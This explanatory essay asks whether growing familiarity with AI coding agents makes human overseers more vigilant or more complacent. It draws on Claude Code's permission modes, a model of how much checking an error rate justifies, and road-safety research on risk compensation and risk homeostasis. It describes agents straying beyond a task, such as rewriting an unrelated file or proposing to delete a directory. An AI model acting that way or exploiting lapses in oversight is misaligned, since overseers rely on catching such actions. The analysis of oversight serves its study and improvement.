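# Does familiarity with AI systems make human overseers more vigilant or more careless?

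## The question, the terms and the argument

Human oversight of AI means watching what an AI system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. The need for it has grown with AI agents, which use tools to take actions, such as running commands or editing files, as well as answering in text. Unlike a mistaken answer, which does harm when someone acts on it, a mistaken action can do harm immediately, for example by deleting a folder before anyone has reviewed the command. Companies and lawmakers therefore rely on an overseer, a person they expect to notice and stop an agent's harmful or mistaken actions. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such a person for high-risk systems. As overseers get used to an agent, they supervise it differently, and researchers disagree about whether this makes them better at catching faults or merely less careful.

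A programmer supervising Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, might run it in Manual mode on her first day. In this mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, the agent asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions would start in auto mode, where an automated check reviews actions in the user's place, so she has to choose Manual mode herself. Each request for her approval is called a permission prompt, and she reads every one. She looks up a command-line option she doesn't recognise, refuses a command that would have deleted a directory, and takes an afternoon to finish a one-hour job.

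Several hundred sessions later she has switched to auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking her first. She describes the task, answers her mail and looks up now and then. She interrupts once, when the agent starts rewriting a file unrelated to the task. When it finishes, she reads the changes to the payment code line by line and skips the rest. Someone who counted approvals would conclude that she had stopped supervising. She might reply that she has learned what to check. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users tend to both auto-approve more and interrupt more as they gain experience.

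### What an overseer can do

Approving actions one at a time is only one way to supervise an agent. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, sort developers' oversight of coding agents by when it happens: setting controls beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it while it works, and reviewing the work afterwards. Claude Code has a control for each stage. Before the work starts, the user can set permissions, such as a rule that blocks a certain command in every mode. In plan mode, the agent reads files and proposes changes, which the user normally approves or rejects before the agent edits any source code. During the work, the user can answer permission prompts, or watch and interrupt. Afterwards, the user can read the diff, which lists the changed lines, and run tests.

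These controls show the overseer different things. A prompt arrives before the harm, but it shows a single command with little of its context. A plan shows what the agent is meant to do, though the agent may depart from it. Interrupting works only if the person happens to be looking. The diff gives the fullest view of the code, but it comes too late to stop an email from being sent or a database from being deleted. A programmer who gives up prompts may therefore have lost protection, or she may have moved her attention to a more useful control. Anthropic takes the view that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, which does not require approving every action. However, an overseer who has stopped looking gains little from being in that position.

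### Three things called familiarity

The programmer's several hundred sessions have given her tool familiarity, which is how long or how often a person has used a particular system. They may or may not have added to her task expertise, which is skill in the work itself, such as programming, with or without AI. They may also have given her failure knowledge, which is knowing how and when this particular system goes wrong. People often call all three "being experienced with AI", but a person can easily have one without the others.

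Task expertise is narrower than a job title. In an example from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a senior engineer who asks a first question about the programming language Rust is a beginner at Rust. Previous sessions with the agent don't change that. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert, even on her first day with the agent, if she can state exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and spots the case it mishandles at the month-end close.

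Failure knowledge need not follow from either. A programmer may run five hundred small, routine jobs without encountering the agent's worst faults, or without noticing them because they surfaced months later in someone else's work. A new colleague who has read the team's incident reports may know on the first morning that the agent forgets earlier design decisions in long sessions. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed described a "sense of familiarity" with what the agent gets wrong and what it nearly always gets right, which is failure knowledge specific to particular tasks. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers' use of AI, borrows the term "functional specificity" from human-factors research to describe trust that varies with a tool's strengths and weaknesses on each task. A lawyer who has seen a tool summarise a hundred contracts well has learned little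 about whether it invents citations. Failure knowledge can also go out of date, since a new version of a model may fail in new places.

### Feeling careful, acting carefully and catching faults

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention, and judges its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, feeling careful or looking busy is not enough. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measures three kinds of oversight separately. Perceived oversight is a person's own view of how carefully and successfully they evaluated the agent's work. Behavioural oversight, or more plainly "visible oversight", is what an observer can see them do, such as opening files and running tests. Effective oversight is finding and correcting real faults, which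 the researchers score by planting a fault and seeing whether the person fixes it.

One of their programming tasks shows how much visible activity can miss. The agent writes code that adds up a member's charges but ignores refunds instead of subtracting them. An overseer can rerun the example that came with the task, ask the agent to check its own work, and even test a cancelled charge without finding the fault. Entering a charge with an equal refund exposes it at once, because the balance should be zero. These checks look much the same in an activity log. An overseer who just reads the line that handles refunds leaves almost no trace in the log, but may find the fault sooner.

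An overseer also has to accept correct output, since a person who rejected everything would stop every fault but get no work done. As *From Process to Evidence* sets out, measuring reliance properly requires both how often the user accepts correct output and how often the user catches incorrect output.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person needs four things to reduce risk in this way: causal power (such as a working stop button), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and how to avert it), self-control (including the ability to keep paying attention) and fitting intentions (wanting to avert the risk). Familiarity can strengthen some of these and weaken others. After several hundred sessions the programmer recognises a dangerous command faster, but she is less likely to be reading when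 it appears. Her intentions are also divided. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the person who oversees an agent is usually also the user who wants the job done.

### When checking less is sensible

We can't call an inspector over-reliant on a machine until we have settled how much inspection would be best. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) makes this point about a chocolate factory, where it is doubtful that anyone should put much effort into finding the one faulty bar in several hundred that the AI missed. Likewise, when an AI agent improves and makes fewer mistakes, an hour of checking finds fewer of them, so the overseer has reason to use that time elsewhere.

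Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how much checking a given error rate justifies. Suppose that a share *q* of an agent's drafts contain a fault. The overseer checks each draft for *V* minutes. If there is a fault, the chance of having found it by then is 1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*), where *κ* is the average time it takes to find one. A fault found in time costs *R* minutes to repair, and a fault that slips through costs a larger number of minutes, *c*, to clear up later. An overseer who wants the lowest expected total goes on checking until a further minute of it costs more than it saves. That point comes at

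*V* = *κ* ln(*q* / *q*†), where *q*† = *κ* / (*c* − *R*).

When the error rate is below *q*†, any checking takes more time than it saves on average. In Lijo's example, a fault takes an average of 5 minutes to find, 10 minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to clear up if the overseer misses it, so *q*† is about 0.85%. With those values, the formula gives these results for three overseers.

| Overseer | True share of faulty drafts | Share the overseer believes | Minutes of checking per draft | Drafts that go out with a fault |
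|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early agent, correct belief | 10% | 10% | 12.3 | 0.85% |
| Improved agent, correct belief | 2% | 2% | 4.3 | 0.85% |
| Early agent, too much trust | 10% | 1% | 0.8 | 8.5% |

The overseer of the improved agent has cut checking by about two thirds and lets through no more faults than before. The overseer with too much trust spends about 12 fewer minutes on each draft but loses about 33 minutes overall, once someone has dealt with the extra faults. Both have become quicker, so speed alone doesn't show which one is careless. "Careless" therefore has to mean checking less than the remaining risk warrants. A reduction in checking that only matches a real fall in risk is calibrated.

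In the model, as long as checking is still worthwhile, a calibrated overseer uses all of the agent's improvement to save time, and the share of faulty drafts that go out stays the same. A constant rate of missed faults therefore does not prove carelessness. The rate stays constant only under some formulas for finding faults, including the one Lijo assumes. Under any formula, however, too much trust never makes the overseer slower or lets fewer faults through.

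The programmer will find this standard hard to apply for two reasons. The cost *c* often falls on a customer or a colleague, and an overseer who counts only her own time will stop checking too early while believing she is being reasonable. She also has to know the error rate. Lijo calculates that to be 95% sure the rate is below 0.85%, she would need to audit 352 drafts of the same kind of work and find no errors in any of them. Sessions she approved without checking do not count towards that number. Checks therefore also help her judge how much to trust the agent, and *When Should Users Check?* (2025) points out that this use matters more, and catching errors less, as agents improve and errors become rare.

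### The argument and its rival

Arbital's *Valley of Dangerous Complacency*, an entry in an online reference work, puts the case for pessimism in terms of a robotic car. If the driver has to grab the wheel every day, the driver stays alert. If the car never errs, relaxing does no harm. The trouble comes with a car that needs rescuing on one day in a hundred. It feels safe, the driver's guard drops and driving skills rust, and after a couple of months the car crashes. Applied to AI agents and pressed as far as it will go, the argument has four premises:

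1. Familiarity lowers the risk that an overseer perceives.
2. People who perceive less risk take less care.
3. When overseers take less care, more faults get through.
4. The loss is as large as the gain from safeguards and skill.

If all four claims are true, an experienced overseer with good safeguards is no better protected than a beginner without them, because experience cancels the safety gains.

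Premise 1 is mainly about tool familiarity, and it may not hold for someone whose long use of a tool included a bad accident. Premise 2 is close to risk compensation, the idea that people take less care, or attempt more, because they feel better protected. Premise 3 can be false, even though it seems obvious. If the programmer would approve a prompt without reading it, she loses no protection by switching it off, and she may read the diff more carefully instead.

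The conclusion depends on premise 4, which is a claim about size. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten harmful actions per thousand sessions get past an overseer, and that a new safeguard would cut this to four if overseers stayed as careful as before. Instead they relax, and the figure settles at seven. The offset, or the share of the expected benefit lost to changed behaviour, is then one half. Premises 1 to 3 are true in this case, but the safeguard is still worth having. Experience would cancel the gain only if the figure rose back to ten, as would be expected under risk homeostasis, the stronger claim that people adjust until their risk returns to a level they accept.

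Mitchell and colleagues reach a pessimistic conclusion for a different reason. They hold that "oversight degrades the overseer", because extended use of AI systems wears down the critical thinking and task skills that oversight requires. The overseer could then miss more faults even if they felt no safer than on the first day, so refuting premises 1 and 2 would not resolve this worry.

The rival argument is that someone who has used an agent for several hundred sessions has seen it fail and remembers where. She can check less, concentrating on the refund logic and the database commands, and still catch more than a beginner who reads every line with equal attention. One possible explanation Anthropic gives for the rise in interruptions is similar, that experienced users have "more honed instincts" for when to step in. Lijo's formula gives an estimate of how large the effect could be when one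 draft in ten is faulty. If knowing where the agent fails halves the time it takes to find a fault, from 5 minutes to 2.5, the right amount of checking falls from 12.3 minutes to 7.9, and the share of drafts that go out with a fault also halves, to about 0.4%.

The rival argument is weakest on where the overseer's lessons come from. She learns where an agent fails only from failures that she sees and traces back to the agent. She learns something true when a test crashes, but when a fault passes unnoticed she wrongly learns that all is well, which supports premise 1. Both can happen to the same overseer, who then knows more about the agent but checks its work less. Her confidence and her count of approvals cannot show which effect is larger, because on either argument she will approve fewer actions individually and feel more confident. The two arguments differ only on how many of the actual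 faults she finds and corrects.

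## Risk compensation: how much of a safety gain people use up

In 1938, Gibson and Crooks put forward a version of premise 2, the claim that people who perceive less risk take less care. They argued that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer, because drivers soon learn the shorter stopping distance and leave only the same relative margin as before. Vrolix (2006) quotes them at the start of a review of later research, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*. Risk compensation theory holds that people "use up" additional safety, as Hedlund put it in a 2000 lecture to a world conference on injury prevention. Most tests of the theory come from road traffic, where official records of deaths and injuries let researchers compare the harm with and without a safeguard.

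### Why protection can lead to more risk

The main benefit of driving faster is arriving sooner, but speed also increases expected harm, which is the chance of a crash multiplied by its severity. A driver who weighs the two will speed up until going any faster would add more expected harm than the time saved is worth. An airbag makes a crash less harmful, so extra speed now adds less expected harm, while the time it saves is worth as much as before. The driver therefore goes faster, rationally exchanging part of the airbag's protection for time.

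Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, write the driver's expected utility as

*E*(*U*) = *Y* + *V*(*s*) − Pr(accident | airbag, *s*) × *L*(airbag, *s*) − *p* × airbag,

where *Y* is income, *s* is speed, *V*(*s*) is what the speed is worth in money, *L* is the cost of an injury and *p* is the price of an airbag. The variable "airbag" is 1 if the car has one and 0 if it doesn't.

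How much faster the driver goes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra speed shrinks and how steeply the danger rises. Suppose the burden of travel time is inversely proportional to speed and expected harm grows with the square of speed. A device that would cut harm by 40% at any given speed then makes it worth driving about 19% faster, so harm falls by only 16%. Under other assumptions, the driver could end up in as much danger as before, or more. The theory therefore gives reason to expect some compensation, but the amount has to be measured.

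### Measuring the offset

The offset can be written as a formula:

offset = 1 − (observed reduction in harm / reduction expected if behaviour stayed the same)

If engineers expect a device to cut injuries by 40% but injuries fall by only 30%, the offset is 1 − 30/40, or 25%. For the driver in the illustration above, the offset is about 60%. The table shows the range of possible results for the same device.

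| Change in injuries | Offset | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Fall of 44% | −10% | People have become more careful, which adds to the benefit |
| Fall of 40% | 0% | The device works as engineers expected |
| Fall of 30% | 25% | A quarter of the benefit is lost |
| No change | 100% | All of the benefit is lost |
| Rise of 10% | 125% | People are worse off than without the device |

Pedestrian crossings may be a case where the offset exceeds 100%. Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) describes a five-year comparison in which vehicles hit 177 pedestrians at 400 painted crossings and 31 at 400 unpainted ones. After accounting for the larger number of people using the painted crossings, pedestrians there were still about twice as likely to be hit. The suggested explanation is that the paint made pedestrians feel safe while drivers took no more care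 than before. The comparison doesn't rule out that the painted crossings were in more dangerous places to begin with.

In the same chapter, the preferred term is "human behavior feedback", because "risk compensation" implies a cause before anyone has demonstrated it. The objection applies to every figure below, because the formula measures a shortfall, which would also appear if engineers had overestimated the device and nobody had changed their behaviour.

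### Peltzman's estimate and its critics

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated an offset of about 100% for a whole programme of car safety regulation. From the mid-1960s the United States had required new cars to have seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. As Vrolix explains, Peltzman took accident data from 1947 to 1972 and used the years before regulation to estimate how death rates varied with alcohol consumption, the share of young drivers, speed, income, the cost of accidents and a time trend. He then used those relationships to predict death rates for the regulated years and compared the predictions with the actual rates.

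Peltzman found no fall in total deaths that he could attribute to the new rules. Deaths had shifted from people in cars to pedestrians, and accidents that damaged only property had become more common, as we would expect if better-protected drivers were taking more risks. Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the conclusion he was most confident of, that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate". In his monograph *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he was more cautious about driver behaviour, writing that the evidence was broadly consistent with "some increase in driver risk-taking".

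This method depends on the projection: if it is too low for the regulated years, effective rules will appear to have had no effect. Critics who reexamined Peltzman's data reported many errors and found that his model failed to predict death rates even for the years before regulation. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) contrasts his result with other research in which seat belts and federal design standards had substantially reduced occupant deaths.

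A later study, *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981), compared regulated and unregulated cars directly, using data on 236,000 vehicles in crashes between 1975 and 1978 and controlling for vehicle type and age. The regulated cars had substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile, and the study estimated about 37,000 fewer deaths in total. They also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's account predicts more.

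Crandall and Graham came closer to Peltzman in a 1984 analysis that Vrolix summarises. They extended the series to 1981 and added variables he had left out, such as the share of driving on rural roads and the average weight of cars. They found signs of extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel the fall in deaths among people in cars, which implies an offset above zero but well below 100%.

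### Seat belts

Seat-belt laws allow a cleaner test than a package of design rules because a belt protects only the person wearing it. If belted drivers take more risks, some of the harm should fall on people outside the car, so researchers look for extra deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

Vrolix reports that Evans and Graham (1991) pooled data from 50 American states and found that seat-belt laws cut occupant deaths by about 8%, roughly what engineers had predicted. In states with weaker enforcement, however, deaths rose by 3.4% among motorcyclists, 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3% among cyclists. The United States had about 35,000 occupant deaths a year in the 1980s and 1990s, and about 5,000 among the other groups. An 8% fall in occupant deaths would therefore save 2,800 lives a year, while an 8.7% rise among the other groups would add 435 deaths. Even if the laws caused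 that whole rise, it would offset about 16% of the lives saved.

Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used data on how many people in each state wore seat belts from 1983 to 1997. A simple comparison between states is misleading because people may be more likely to wear belts where the roads are dangerous. In that comparison, higher belt use went with more deaths, both inside and outside cars. Cohen and Einav therefore compared each state with itself over time, allowed for nationwide changes from year to year, and used only the changes in belt use that resulted from passing or tightening a law.

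Cohen and Einav found that deaths among car occupants fell as seat belt use rose, while deaths among everyone else showed no statistically significant change. One version of their estimates gave about 13 extra deaths outside cars for every 100 occupants saved, with a margin of error from 13 fewer to 40 more. In another version, deaths outside cars fell slightly. However, when they left belt use out and looked directly at the laws, states that let police stop a driver just for being unbelted had about 8% more deaths outside cars. They could not explain this effect, which disappeared in an alternative specification.

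Their study also shows that a wrong prediction can look like risk compensation. The federal government estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 5,536 lives a year, while Cohen and Einav estimated 1,500 to 3,000. Using these numbers in the formula gives an offset of between 46% and 73%. But Cohen and Einav attribute the gap to how belt use was measured. The government had estimated it from drivers in fatal accidents, which gives a different figure from observing ordinary traffic, so its prediction could be too high even if drivers became no more reckless.

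*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson et al., 2023) reproduced the original estimates and added 22 years of data. Using newer statistical methods, it linked the stricter laws to 5 to 9 percent fewer occupant deaths. The earlier evidence from Science Serving Society also points to little change in driving. On a test track, drivers did not systematically change their speed when they put on or took off a belt. The chapter's overall judgement for belt laws corresponds to an offset between −20% and 10%.

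### Airbags and anti-lock brakes

State totals can't show which drivers bought the safer cars. If careful people buy airbags first, airbags will seem to prevent crashes that those people would have avoided anyway. Winston and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by studying 1,307 individual drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, when many cars still had neither airbags nor anti-lock brakes. Over those years, 271 switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with anti-lock brakes. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to choose cars with this equipment. The researchers modelled that choice together with the accidents, using insurance discounts and earlier ownership of the same equipment to explain who bought it.

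Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. Winston and colleagues concluded that drivers had traded the added safety for quicker trips, which cancelled the devices' modest benefits. They add that the devices may still be worth having, since people benefit from arriving sooner.

The numbers are too uncertain to support a complete offset, however. The best estimate is that airbags cut the chance of an evident injury by about 20%, with a standard error of 25 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a fall of roughly 70% to a rise of roughly 30%. Winston and colleagues also give the government's engineering prediction as a 20% cut in injuries in one passage and as up to 40% in another. The first figure implies no offset, and the second implies an offset of 50%. The data include only 16 accidents that caused an evident injury or worse, so the study could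 fail to detect a real benefit even if drivers had not used it up.

The study also did not measure how anyone drove. Its evidence for more aggressive driving comes from other sources, including a report that taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes followed other vehicles more closely. In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston later argued that individual data, national or state totals and controlled experiments all have basic limitations for studying road safety.

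### Bicycle helmets

In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) told participants that they were wearing an eye tracker, which was mounted on either a baseball cap or a bicycle helmet. Those in helmets scored higher on laboratory measures of risk-taking, although the tasks involved no danger that a helmet could reduce. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet reminded participants of safety without their noticing. If so, people can take more risks without first calculating that they are safer. But the experiment didn't measure injuries, so it can't show how much of a helmet's protection cyclists use up by taking more risks.

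Studies of actual cycling mostly do not find the effect. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies based on surveys, crash data or experiments. Two supported risk compensation, three gave mixed results and 18 did not support it. Ten linked helmets to safer cycling, which may mean only that cautious people wear them. Counting studies also gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* (2023) describes a more direct check by Olivier and Creighton, who adjusted the estimated protection from helmets for possible compensation and found it nearly unchanged, which suggests that compensation offsets almost none of the benefit.

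Other people might also take more risks around a cyclist who wears a helmet. Walker reported in 2007 that motorists left him less room when overtaking if he wore one, but *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing* re-analysed his data and did not find that helmets led to dangerously close passes. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (2023) reports that people do come nearer to someone in a mask, but that this compensation is "at best partial".

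### When people compensate

A seat belt prevents 40% to 50% of deaths among front-seat occupants in a crash. The calculating driver described earlier would use up more than half of a benefit that large, yet real drivers seem to use up little of it. Hedlund's four conditions for compensation, which Vrolix sets out, help to explain why:

- **Visibility:** the person notices the measure.
- **Effect:** it changes how the task feels, or how risky it seems.
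- **Motivation:** the person has something to gain by behaving differently.
- **Control:** the person is free to do so.

Compensation is unlikely if any of these four conditions is missing. Studded winter tyres meet them all. A driver can hear and feel the tyres grip, gets home sooner by taking bends faster, and is free to choose the speed. Swedish researchers who secretly measured speeds on a curve found that cars with studded tyres went faster than cars without them. The cars with studs still had a larger margin against skidding, so their drivers had used up only part of the benefit.

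Science Serving Society also describes an experiment on acceleration. Drivers in a stationary car had to judge the last moment at which they would cross in front of an approaching one. The experimenters switched the drivers' car between normal and restricted acceleration, and the drivers practised with each setting first. Normal acceleration gave them an extra 0.50 seconds of safety margin, but they accepted gaps that were 0.37 seconds shorter, using up 74% of the added margin. This offset is measured in seconds and may differ from the offset in crashes.

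Steel beams inside car doors should prompt little compensation. Most drivers don't know whether their car has them, so the first condition isn't met and the others hardly matter. Seat belts should prompt somewhat more. Drivers notice them and remain free to speed up, but a belt doesn't make the car stop or corner any better, and it helps only in a crash. Drivers can feel better brakes working every day, and Vrolix cites several studies that found more compensation for measures that prevent accidents, such as better brakes, than for measures that make accidents less harmful, such as airbags.

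Premise 2 therefore holds only under some conditions. People are more likely to become less careful when they notice the protection, benefit from relying on it and are free to change what they do. By this reasoning, a programmer is more likely to relax when a safeguard visibly takes over her permission prompts than when a filter runs unseen, although road studies don't show how large the difference would be.

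### A new safeguard is different from growing experience

These studies measure how people respond to new protection. But the programmer with several hundred sessions behind her may have the same safeguards as on her first day, and may have relaxed simply because little has gone wrong.

Studded tyres give a driver more grip, so even if he drives faster he can be safer than before. But an overseer who relaxes after a run of good sessions may be supervising an agent that makes as many mistakes as ever. Then there is no expected reduction in harm for her to use up, the formula would divide by zero, and any extra faults she misses are a loss. If experience has also made her better at finding faults, the gain from that skill is the expected reduction, and we can ask how much of it she loses by paying less attention.

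The two responses also overlap, since people have to learn how well a safeguard protects them before they can rely on it. Gibson and Crooks's driver had to get used to the new brakes, and the drivers in the acceleration experiment had practised. Most laboratory studies leave little time for this. COSSA (2023) describes a simulated roofing job in which participants laid shingles on a real sloping roof while a virtual scene made them feel 20 feet up. The researchers compared three levels of protection, but not how a roofer's behaviour changes between the first week and the tenth year.

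Habit may affect risk compensation. In a cycling experiment, adults who usually wore a helmet rode more slowly without one, while those who didn't usually wear one rode at the same speed either way. The regular wearers may have learned to rely on their helmets, or more cautious people may have chosen to wear them. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same people as they get used to one piece of equipment.

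## Risk homeostasis theory and its critics

Most of the road studies found that people offset part of a safeguard's benefit by taking less care, and often only a small part. Gerald Wilde, a psychologist at Queen's University in Canada, argued that in the long run they offset all of it. He set out this theory, risk homeostasis, in 1982 and expanded it in the book *Target Risk* (1994). If he was right, premise 4 of the pessimistic argument, that the loss of care is as large as the gain, holds for almost any safeguard, however well designed.

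### Target risk

In Wilde's theory, people accept the level of risk at which they expect to gain most on balance, which he calls their target level of risk. They do not try to minimize risk, since avoiding all risk from traffic would mean staying at home. The target level depends on four expected advantages and disadvantages.

| What the person expects | Example from driving | Effect on the target if it grows |
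|---|---|---|
| Benefits of risky behaviour | Arriving sooner | Rises |
| Costs of risky behaviour | Repair bills, speeding fines | Falls |
| Benefits of safe behaviour | An insurance discount for a year without a claim | Falls |
| Costs of safe behaviour | Lost time, teasing from friends | Rises |

A driver compares the risk she perceives with her target, the level of risk she is willing to take. Her perception depends on her past experience, how the road ahead looks and her confidence in her own skill. When she perceives less risk than her target, she speeds up or lets her attention wander, and when she perceives more, she slows down or takes the train instead. Everybody's choices over a year add up to that year's accidents. People then hear about or experience those accidents, revise their idea of how dangerous driving is, and adjust again.

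A simplified version of the model fits in one line. Suppose people perceive *k* times the actual risk, so that *k* is 1 for someone who judges it correctly, and let *T* be their target. They adjust until *k* × actual risk = *T*, which gives

actual risk = *T* / *k*.

This formula has no term for brakes, airbags or road surfaces. If a new device would cut risk by 40% with behaviour unchanged, people who judge the risk correctly will drive 67% more dangerously (1 / 0.6 = 1.67) and return to the original level of risk. The risk can fall permanently only if people lower their target or keep believing that the roads are more dangerous than they are.

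The British geographer John Adams calls his version of the model a "risk thermostat". A heating thermostat keeps a room near its set temperature even if someone opens a window, much as Wilde's drivers return to their target level of risk after their brakes change. But a thermostat measures the temperature, while drivers rely on an impression of the danger that can be wrong for years. The comparison also suggests a fixed setting, whereas a late start or a carful of friends can quickly change a driver's target. Adams treats the thermostat as an aid to thinking and doesn't expect anyone to quantify it.

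### What the theory adds to risk compensation

Risk compensation means that people take less care when they feel better protected, which could offset 5% or 80% of the safety gain. Wilde's theory adds that the offset is close to 100% over time, unless people change the level of risk they accept. People need time to discover how well a safeguard works, so a short study that finds little adjustment can't refute the theory. Policies that change how much risk people accept can still reduce accidents, but Wilde expected other policies to fail.

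Complete compensation does not follow from Wilde's assumption that people seek the largest net benefit. The driver in the earlier illustration did so, and he drove about 19% faster when a device cut harm by 40%. To cancel the whole benefit he would have had to drive 29% faster, and the last part of that increase would have added more danger than the time saved was worth to him. The device had changed which level of risk was best, so he had no reason to return to the old one. Janssen and Tenkink raised this difficulty in the late 1980s. Wilde therefore needs evidence that the target level of risk stays the same when the equipment changes.

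The two claims are easy to confuse because many writers, sometimes including Wilde, use both names for the same idea. Adams (2007), in *Risk compensation deniers*, quotes research for British street-design guidance that lists "risk homeostasis" among the most important variables and describes it as drivers adjusting "to maintain a consistent level of risk". He also says this thinking underpins shared space, Hans Monderman's approach to street design, in which planners remove kerbs, signs and markings so that drivers feel less secure and take more care. Shared space depends only on risk compensation. If drivers returned to a constant level of risk, the benefit would fade once they learned that these streets were safer than they felt.

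### The Munich taxi trial

Wilde's best-known evidence comes from a Munich taxi company that fitted part of its fleet with anti-lock brakes in the 1980s. These brakes stop the wheels from locking, so a driver can still steer while braking hard. Over three years the company's taxis had 747 accidents. The taxis with anti-lock brakes had a slightly higher accident rate than those with ordinary brakes, though the difference was not statistically significant, and their accidents were about as severe.

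The researchers, Aschenbrenner and Biehl, also measured how the drivers drove. They hid accelerometers in ten taxis of each kind and recorded more very hard braking in the taxis with anti-lock brakes. They then sent observers posing as ordinary passengers on 113 trips along an 18-kilometre route. The drivers didn't know about the observers, and the observers didn't know which brakes the taxi had. Drivers with anti-lock brakes took bends more sharply, kept to their lane less accurately, merged less smoothly and had more near-collisions. They also drove faster at one of four measuring points.

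The behavioural results are hard to attribute to bias, because cautious drivers could not choose the safer car, as private owners can, and the observers' expectations could not have affected what they saw. The accident totals are weaker evidence. Equal accident rates imply a complete offset only if anti-lock brakes would otherwise have prevented accidents, and the trial did not measure how many they would have prevented. The number may have been small in dry city traffic. Part of the result may also have a mechanical explanation, which is that taxis with anti-lock brakes stopped sooner and cars behind ran into them. These taxis had fewer than their share of the accidents that were the taxi driver's fault and more than their share of the others.

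Critics cite a finding by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research body, that motorcycles with anti-lock brakes were 37% less likely to be in a fatal crash. But motorcyclists have more to gain from these brakes than taxi drivers do, because a locked wheel can throw a rider off. Kahane and Dang's 2009 evaluation of American vehicles for the federal road safety agency is a closer comparison. They found that anti-lock brakes in passenger cars cut non-fatal crashes by about 6% and had almost no net effect on fatal ones. Wilde could cite the result for fatal crashes as support, but the drop in non-fatal crashes is inconsistent with drivers fully offsetting the safety benefit.

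In a further year of the trial, the company made drivers pay part of the cost of repairs and threatened to dismiss those with especially bad accident records. Accidents then fell, regardless of which brakes the taxis had. Wilde argued that the drivers had kept the same target level of risk when their brakes improved and lowered it when accidents began to cost them money. But drivers who have to pay for damage also have a reason not to report it, so some of the fall may have been due to unreported accidents.

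### Sweden switches to the right

On 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Road deaths fell from about 1,310 in 1966 to about 1,080 in 1967, then climbed back to about 1,300 by 1970. Wilde estimated that deaths returned to their earlier trend after about 18 months. He argued for the theory in a published debate, *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety* (Wilde, Robertson and Pless, 2002), where he explained that drivers were more cautious until they found the danger smaller than they had thought.

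However, the authorities also ran a huge publicity campaign, put extra police on the roads and temporarily lowered speed limits. Over the first two months, fatal accidents were far below average, while the total number of accidents was about average. Slower traffic would produce this pattern, since drivers would still make mistakes but would hit each other less hard. Fear could have slowed them down, but so could the lower speed limits.

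Even if fear explains the whole fall, Sweden is a poor test of complete compensation. The switch made the roads seem more dangerous without making them permanently safer, so drivers had no lasting safety gain to offset by taking more risks. In the simplified formula, *k* rose above 1, actual risk fell, and both returned to normal as people learned. The same result would follow if people respond to perceived danger and their perceptions improve with practice. Sweden does show that caution can fade within a couple of years when a new situation proves less dangerous than people feared.

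### A century of road deaths

Wilde also pointed out that the death rate per head on North American roads was about the same in 1996 as in 1923, despite decades of improvements to cars and roads. He argued that if the aim is fewer deaths, judging road safety by deaths per kilometre driven makes no more sense than judging suicide prevention by deaths per kilometre of available rope. Whether deaths are measured per head or per kilometre driven makes a large difference in official US figures.

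| Year | Road deaths per 100,000 people | Road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1923 | 16.0 | 21.0 |
| 1937 | 29.4 | 14.0 |
| 1972 | 26.0 | 4.3 |
| 1996 | 15.9 | 1.7 |
| 2014 | 10.3 | 1.1 |

Between 1923 and 1996, US traffic deaths per mile fell by about 92%, while miles driven per person rose from about 760 to about 9,400, so deaths per person hardly changed. Wilde would say that Americans drove more because driving had become safer. But Americans also became much richer, cars became cheaper, and suburbs grew where people could hardly live without a car. Most Americans would probably have driven more even if driving had become no safer.

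The match between 1923 and 1996 also depends on choosing those two years. The rate per head had nearly doubled by 1937, and by 2014 it was about a third below its 1996 level. *Behavioural and Analytical Considerations in Transport Safety Policy* describes dramatic reductions in road deaths and injuries in Sweden and the United Kingdom over 40 years, per head and per kilometre driven. To reconcile these falls with his theory, Wilde has to say that Swedes, Britons and Americans all came to want less risk.

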